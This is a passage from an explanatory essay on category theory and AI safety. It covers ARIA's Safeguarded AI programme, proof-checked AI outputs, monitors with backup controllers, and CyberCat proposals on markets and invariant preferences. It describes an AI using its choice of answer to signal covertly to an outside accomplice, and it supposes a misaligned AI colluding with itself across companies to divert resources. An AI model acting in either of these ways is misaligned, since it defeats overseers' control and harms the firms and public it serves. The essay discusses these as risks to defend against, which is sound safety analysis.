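The same four researchers also studied the internal model principle from control theory. Suppose that nights are cold, days are mild, and a controller holds a room at exactly 20 degrees. The room's temperature no longer shows whether it is night, so the controller needs an internal cycle to raise the power at the right times. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, spell out what the general result requires. The environment must run independently of the controller. The whole system must eventually reach the target states and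 stay there, and from then on the controller's state must evolve independently of what it senses. Under these conditions, the controller is a simplified copy of the whole system.

Getting a copy of the environment alone also requires assuming that each environment state occurs with exactly one state of everything else, an assumption Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. The thermostat above violates the sensing requirement, since it keeps reacting to readings inside the target range, but the good regulator theorem still applies to it. The internal-model paper uses charts and Markov categories, not parametrised optics. The subject is still open enough that Corfield (2026), in *Categorical systems theory*, made the division of systems into agents and controllers a starting point for an informal seminar.

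### Cybernetic laws without category theory

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want a science of AI agents based on classical cybernetics, but use no category theory. Their agents are language models that repeatedly choose an action, such as running a program, and read the result. They turn six cybernetic laws into six design principles.

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how well a regulator can control its environment. The variety V of a system is the logarithm of the number of its distinguishable states. If a regulator R acts on an environment E, the outcome has a variety of at least V(E) − V(R), so complete control requires V(R) ≥ V(E). With eight possible disturbances and two possible responses, the varieties are 3 bits and 1 bit, so the outcome has a variety of at least 2 bits, or four different outcomes.

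The law holds only if different disturbances require different responses, an assumption that Wang and colleagues leave out. The doorstop has a variety of zero but can still hold a door open in a building with any number of states. If closing a window deals equally well with rain, sleet and hail, one response is enough for all three.

Wang and colleagues apply the law to both an agent's actions and its internal states, and require each to have at least as much variety as the environment. Nobody can count the relevant states of a large codebase, so the inequality is more a metaphor than a calculation. But it does suggest where to look for failures. For example, a coding agent that can only edit text can't repair a broken build system, however well it reasons. Their feedback principle leads to more specific advice. Agents sometimes carry on with their old plan after seeing a test fail, so they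 recommend software that rejects further edits until the agent has written a diagnosis of the failure.

They assume that their systems are agents, as the weak claim does, so they don't help with the rock. But engineers can test the advice by running the same agent with and without the diagnosis rule and counting how many bugs it fixes. A parametrised optic of the same agent would show where the test result enters and which component receives it, but would not predict whether the agent uses it.

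### The reply that agency is always relative

Supporters of the strong claim can answer that every account of agency depends on an observer's model, so it is unfair to fault optics for this. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can call a system an agent without four prior commitments: where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the boundary, since the stick can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. For goals, they mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, since one can describe doing exactly that as its goal.

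Parametrised optics do make some of these commitments visible, so two people who disagree about an agent are more likely to notice if they have drawn it differently.

The reply answers anyone who demands a definition of agency free of all choices, but it doesn't establish the strong claim. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for moving between frames and know which quantities are the same in all of them. Categorical cybernetics has rules for redrawing a system, but no comparable result about what must stay the same about the system's goals in every reasonable drawing. Abel and colleagues also leave the choice of frame open, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

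Jørgensen and colleagues come closer to such a result with actor-critic learning. In a detailed model, the actor maximises the critic's predictions and the critic minimises its own errors, so neither pursues the reward. In a coarser model, a single agent pursues the reward. They use causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one, to explain when the coarser model is legitimate. Agency remains relative to a model, but some models can be ruled out as wrong.

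The strong claim needs a theorem of this kind that depends on optics, with conditions that exclude rocks and springs and a conclusion about how the remaining systems must behave. Researchers could also test the claim by training many small networks on known objectives and asking several teams to infer those objectives without being told them. One team would use parametrised optics, and the others would use causal graphs or plain state machines. Each team would then predict what the networks do when the rewards change and training resumes. Better predictions from the optics team would favour the strong claim. If the other teams did equally well, the weak claim would be enough to explain why optics fit so many goal-directed systems.

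## Institutions and their proposed routes to AI safety

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest programme funding this kind of mathematics. It seeks proofs that particular programs and controllers designed by AI will behave safely, a goal that doesn't depend on optics being a theory of agency. Smaller groups have proposed other routes from category theory to safe AI, mostly in blog posts.

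### The people and the money

The Strathclyde group that wrote the foundations paper has partly dispersed. Gavranović went to work for Symbolica, and Capucci is an independent researcher with an ARIA grant. Rischel and Rodríguez Sakamoto finished doctorates at Strathclyde in 2025. Hedges co-founded the CyberCat Institute. Baez lists Hedges and Ghani among the people at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a non-profit company that designs programming languages based on category theory.

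The CyberCat Institute exists partly to start companies. According to the CyberCat Institute (2025), a network of researchers formed in 2022 and a year later turned the Open Game Engine into a company, 20squares, whose money helped to set up the institute as a non-profit in 2024. A second venture sells a pricing engine and has an international airline as a client, and a third has raised money for a new approach to quantum cryptography. The institute wants to spin off one or two companies a year and prioritises this over its other activities. Its stated mission is now "governance and control for the age of AI", but in December 2025 its *Categories* page listed only three posts on AI safety, the latest from March 2024.

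The Topos Institute is a mathematics research institute in Berkeley, run by Brendan Fong, who co-wrote *Backprop as Functor*. Three of its researchers, Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch, won an ARIA grant and moved to a new UK branch. Baez (2025) reports in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that ARIA provides most of the branch's money. The institute was still advertising jobs in Oxford and Berkeley in autumn 2026.

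Symbolica shows how fragile commercial support can be. The investor Vinod Khosla gave George Morgan $2 million to start the company, then $30 million more after the position paper on categorical deep learning. Morgan hired several category theorists but still preferred his own earlier approach. According to Baez, Morgan eventually fired some of them and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from giving their side in public. Symbolica was trying to improve machine learning rather than make it safer.

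ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, which pays for software, social science and applications as well as theory. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active, including Myers's and Capucci's, and 7 were closed, including GLAIVE's. Some of the others, such as a project on certificates for random processes, aren't mainly category theory.

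### Optics and double-categorical systems theory

Hedges and the CyberCat Institute work mainly with parametrised optics. Myers and colleagues at Topos work on double-categorical systems theory, also called the double operadic theory of systems. The theories overlap, and Capucci has worked on both. Parametrised optics describe how settings go into a learner or player and how feedback comes back. Double-categorical systems theory instead starts with systems that already have states and describes how to connect them and what the connected system will do.

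Its two kinds of arrow correspond to these two questions. One describes wiring, and the other compares the behaviour of systems. *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) gives a simple example. A machine has state 0 or 1, flips when it receives a 1, and outputs its current state. Suppose one such machine receives a 1 at every step and sends its output to another. With the first machine's state written first, the pair goes through 00, 10, 01 and 11 and then repeats, so wiring together two machines that count to two gives one that counts to four.

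As with the heated room earlier, a map from a clock into the pair describes how the pair behaves. A map out of a complicated system into a simple stable one can show that the complicated system is stable. The theory also covers epidemics and supply chains, which may have no backward pass.

Corfield puts this theory at the centre of Safeguarded AI, so the programme's £59 million is not evidence of an investment that large in optics. The theory includes lenses as one way of wiring systems together. Corfield writes at the end of the slides that the researchers "expect" the approach to provide guarantees about composite systems.

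### Checking what a powerful AI produces

Safeguarded AI began as a plan for AI systems that are too dangerous to put on the internet, or even to talk to, but not too clever to contain. Baez compares it to building a box for a genie. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was trying to design only the box, which would check each of the AI's answers before releasing it.

| Step | Evidence so far |
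| --- | --- |
| Experts model a system, such as an electricity grid, by joining smaller models | theorems about joining models, and some example models; accuracy at full scale is assumed |
| The people affected agree on a safety specification | assumed |
| An isolated AI designs a controller and proves that it meets the specification | AI systems can prove theorems; doing this for large physical systems is assumed |
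| A small, trusted program checks the proof | shown |
| A monitor hands over to a backup controller if reality departs from the model | established engineering; that it will act in time is assumed in each new setting |
| Companies and governments insist on this procedure | assumed |

The best evidence for proof checking comes from HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers built software with formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, and the components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. One of the test systems was a manned helicopter. But HACMS predates Safeguarded AI, and its success did not depend on optics.

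Nora Ammann's *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai* (2025) suggests pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup and proving only that the backup could still rescue the system. The proof then doesn't have to cover the controller's whole future. Suppose a backup boiler can keep a building's pipes from freezing whenever the building is above 5 degrees. The advanced controller may carry on if the building will still be above 5 degrees two steps later. If not, the backup takes over at the next step, while it can still save the pipes. This makes the proof much easier, although someone has to establish what the backup can do.

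A correct answer could still carry a hidden message. For example, the AI could choose among several valid designs to signal something to an outside accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few engineering problems have exactly one solution, so Ammann also allows a weaker rule that limits how much choice the AI has.

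### The pivot to tooling and cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI originally included a machine-learning track, in which ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to train AI systems to write models and proofs. ARIA paid teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the track shortly before the final applications were due.

Dalrymple gives the reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the programme wanted to develop would probably arrive without its help. Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. When the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple agreed.

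ARIA expanded the tooling track instead. The track was originally meant to produce tools for physical systems run by software, such as power grids. It now also covers verifying software and hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall (a program that filters network traffic) with a proof that it works. Power stations and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires but now use the internet, and AI is enabling more people to attack them.

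ARIA then changed the applications track, which was meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA says progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. It dropped the planned second round of physical applications, let existing projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity.

In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build things that are hard to attack. By December, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked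 proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team tries to break each system. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The pivot kept the technical steps in the table and dropped the last step. That makes the programme more likely to produce something useful, but it changes the goal. A verified firewall protects against an AI that someone else has released, whereas the gatekeeper was meant to control how people use the AI in the first place.

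Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of this family of approaches, had made a similar point in a comment on Ammann's 2025 article, writing that better software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replied that AI companies are nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a stolen copy could ruin any plan for using AI safely. This is a good reason to count security as part of AI safety, but it supports all security work, verified or not.

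### What remains of the category theory

The theory contracts continued unchanged, but the argument for them is different now. In the thesis, Ammann calls for a common foundation in which people and AI agents can express many kinds of model. Engineers already have many modelling languages, such as differential equations for continuous change and Petri nets for events that move items between places, and a real system may need several of them at once. Ammann is betting that category theory can supply the foundation, because circuits, Petri nets and string diagrams are all collections of objects related by rules.

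The thesis compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which database companies built an industry. The main users this time would be AI agents. Capucci is more modest in a comment under Baez's report, calling the work "next-gen control theory" and saying that much of it combines existing methods, with the novelty mostly in "doing all of it at once".

The research lab Ink & Switch hosts a programme notebook in which researchers extend Petri nets to cover randomness and continuous change, then apply them to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. Another project there, alifib, is an experimental language whose programs are diagrams. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. These examples show that people can write such models,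 but not yet that an AI-designed controller can run a supply chain with a proof of its behaviour.

The closest connection to lenses is Capucci and Myers's work on combining Lyapunov certificates, which is on the new thesis's reading list. A certificate suits this programme because it can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. An AI can search for one by any method, including training a neural network, and a small trusted program only has to verify the result.

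However, the turn to cybersecurity weakens the short-term case for a new foundation. Engineers verified HACMS's software with existing tools, and a team could verify a firewall the same way. The categorical approach has more to offer for systems that mix software, physics and chance. Ammann still plans to move towards such systems as the tools mature, but the programme has little more than a year left.

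### Preferences built into the architecture

Hedges has proposed constraining an AI's internal structure instead of checking its output. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) suggests designing neural networks that act on certain preferences "no matter what" they learn. People would first decide which states of the world are good or bad. Researchers would then turn that decision into a condition on the network's architecture that training could not violate. A network with an accurate picture of the world would act to bring about the good states and avoid the bad ones.

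Researchers have shown that training can't break a constraint built into an architecture. The two-pixel layer described earlier, for example, treats swapped images consistently whatever its two weights are. The step from preferences to architecture is still missing. Hedges says work on it would have to start with how preferences, which actions optimise, relate to loss, which training optimises. Hedges's only hint about the mathematics is that preferences probably need coalgebras, rather than the algebras of categorical deep learning, because they concern a network's outputs.

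Even with that step, the guarantee might cover the wrong thing. One could put a fixed rule after a network that controls the heating, so that the heating always comes on when the thermometer reads below 18 degrees, however the network is trained. But the preference is about the room's temperature, and a thermometer beside a radiator might read 22 when the room is at 15, so the heating could stay off.

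Hedges acknowledges that a system with invariant preferences can only be as safe as its model of the world is accurate, and that it might even learn to deceive itself. Safeguarded AI intends people to write the model, but Hedges would rather have AI learn it by a method with provable accuracy. So this route doesn't avoid the problem of world models. It had no funding when Hedges proposed it, and the post pitches a research project and doesn't report results.

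### Economies and connected machines

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) is about AI systems that set prices and manage supplies. Companies that seem to decide independently may use the same software or language model. In game terms, one agent may be attached to several decisions, which changed the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Shared software doesn't always have this effect, because two airlines can run the same program and each set it to maximise only their own profit.

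Earlier research had found that simple Q-learning programs settle on prices above the Nash equilibrium, as if they were colluding. The institute's researchers found that this behavior depends on exactly how the programs are trained and disappears when they learn independently in simulated markets.

The institute proposes to model such markets with the Open Game Engine, replace the players with AI systems, look for harmful behaviour, and give the results to regulators. The engine could already pass a player's decisions to a Q-learning program, but using language models as players was only a plan. The proposal also assumes that the simulated markets resemble real ones closely enough for regulators to rely on them. The institute hopes to prove general theorems about AI in markets as well, which would be more convincing than a set of simulations, but the post contains none.

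The institute's post also describes a more speculative danger, which it presents as hypothetical. If one AI with the wrong goal made purchasing decisions for many companies, it could collude with itself and slowly divert resources. Supply chains can hide a lot, as when the US government secretly obtained the materials for the first nuclear weapons.

In *How to stay locally safe in a global world* (2023), Jade Master, who also worked on GLAIVE's ARIA project, studied the more general problem of whether a machine that starts in an acceptable state can ever leave its safe states. The method starts with the set of starting states, adds every state the machine can reach in one step, and repeats this until no new states appear. The machine is safe if the final set contains only safe states.

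Connecting a system to another can make new states reachable. Suppose a machine alternates between states 1 and 2, and state 3 is unsafe. The search finds only 1 and 2. Connecting the machine to another could add transitions from 2 to a new state 4 and from 4 to 3. The search would then find all four states, although the original machine's own rules haven't changed. For a large network the full search may be impractical, so Master (2024) outlines a method that avoids it by using the network's structure. The definition and the search are sound mathematics, but applying them to AI requires a list of the system's states and possible transitions. That is realistic for a small protocol but not for a language model with access to the internet.

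A related proposal concerns institutions that oversee AI. Zargham and Hedges, in *AI of Theseus*, point out that people's values change, so an AI system needs a way to change too. They write its settings as φ and the record of people's judgements of its decisions as E, and look for a rule g that gives the new settings:

φ⁺ = g(φ, E)

Here the public adjusts the system through the familiar parameter port. If the settings change after every complaint, people can manipulate the system or make it swing back and forth. If they change only on a fixed schedule, the system may lag behind or waste effort. Zargham and Hedges aim to find a rule for changing the settings that remains stable and protects minorities. Their proposal assumes that whoever runs the AI would let the public's rule change it.

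### Better concepts of agency

The remaining route is the least developed. A precise definition of an agent could lead to a test that identifies a trained network's goals before the network acts on them. Developers could then retrain the network or decide not to release it. The existing theorems give conditions under which an observer may describe a machine as having beliefs and goals, but the rest of this route is assumed. The earlier problem also remains, because several goals may fit the same behaviour.

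People are still working on how to define an agent. Toby Smithe, who studies compositional methods for Bayesian inference, wrote under Baez's list of category theorists in AI that he had "a fairly neat story" about what an agent is.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to Safeguarded AI is that a proof about a model establishes nothing about the world if the model is wrong, and that an accurate model of anything important would be too large to build. Ammann replies that an inexact model is enough if it gives a range of possibilities that includes the truth.

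Suppose a room is at 21 degrees and must not fall below 18. If the model assumes that the room loses between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees an hour with the heating off, the predicted temperature after two hours is between 18.6 and 19.4 degrees, so switching the heating off for that long is provably safe even if the exact rate is unknown. But if someone opens a window and the room loses 2 degrees an hour, it will reach 17. The model could allow for open windows, but then the predicted range after two hours would include 17, and switching the heating off for that long could not be proved safe.

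A monitor would help here. With the window open, the room would be at 20 degrees after half an hour, below the model's minimum of 20.4, so a backup controller could turn the heating on. This works because rooms cool slowly and heating can warm them up again. A monitor would be less reassuring for a failure that happens in a second or can't be reversed.

Ammann also argues that models can leave out most details. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. As Ammann admits, nobody had proved how far the springs might differ from real rubber. The robot is evidence that simple models can be good enough, but it doesn't show that they can support a guarantee.

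Hatfield-Dodds thinks it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative in the cases that matter. Another commenter asks how anyone could write such a model of human psychology, since one of the dangers is that an AI will manipulate people. Ammann doesn't claim to have one. The approach is meant for areas that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do, and Ammann explicitly excludes chatbots. These limits make the proposal more credible, but they leave out much of what people use AI for.

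Specifications raise a similar difficulty, because a proof rules out only the harms that someone thought to write down. Ammann replies that it is easier to list the states a system must avoid than to describe everything people value, and that people can at least inspect a written specification. Other AI systems could help by searching for surprising cases that the specification allows. As AI takes over the proofs, though, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification, so people will have to read it carefully.

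Critics also point out that today's AI systems are trained networks, and no diagram specifies their goals. A modeller can draw a network as a parametrised optic with a loss at one end, but this describes the training and not the goals the network will have afterwards. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the weights of large models are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but replies that Safeguarded AI doesn't require reasoning about them, because its guarantee concerns the controller that the network produces and so holds regardless of the network's goals.

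This is a strong reply when the AI's work ends in something people can check, such as a program or a timetable. It doesn't help with an agent that sends emails and browses websites while it works, because there is no finished product to check before the agent acts. Hedges's invariant preferences would apply to such an agent, but they depend on the step that is still missing. The models of markets treat AI systems as players whose behaviour is observed, so people can use them to find a problem without learning the goals behind it.

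The last major objection is speed. Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. Others replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would provide tests. Ammann answered that AI would do much of the work, since success rates on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

Events have supported that answer. Dalrymple could cancel the machine-learning track because general-purpose models were improving so fast, and in Ammann's new thesis it is normal for large numbers of AI agents to write proofs. But the same progress was too fast for the plan to put gatekeepers between powerful AI and the public. Writing proofs faster doesn't speed up the work of persuading governments or discovering that a model leaves out something relevant, such as the open window.

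Some category theorists object on different grounds. Baez declined to join the programme and generally avoids working on AI, partly because of a dislike of fashionable topics and partly because people mainly use AI to add to the wealth and power of those who already have both. Baez also points out that mathematics this general is easy to put to other uses. The theory Myers is developing for ARIA drew on Baez's work, which Baez's team uses to model epidemics. Capucci accepts that nobody can rule out harmful uses at this level of abstraction, but thinks withdrawing from applications would waste the resources society has given mathematicians. Capucci would rather work on problems such as balancing electricity grids, which experts still do largely by hand, and take part in politics to influence how people use the results.
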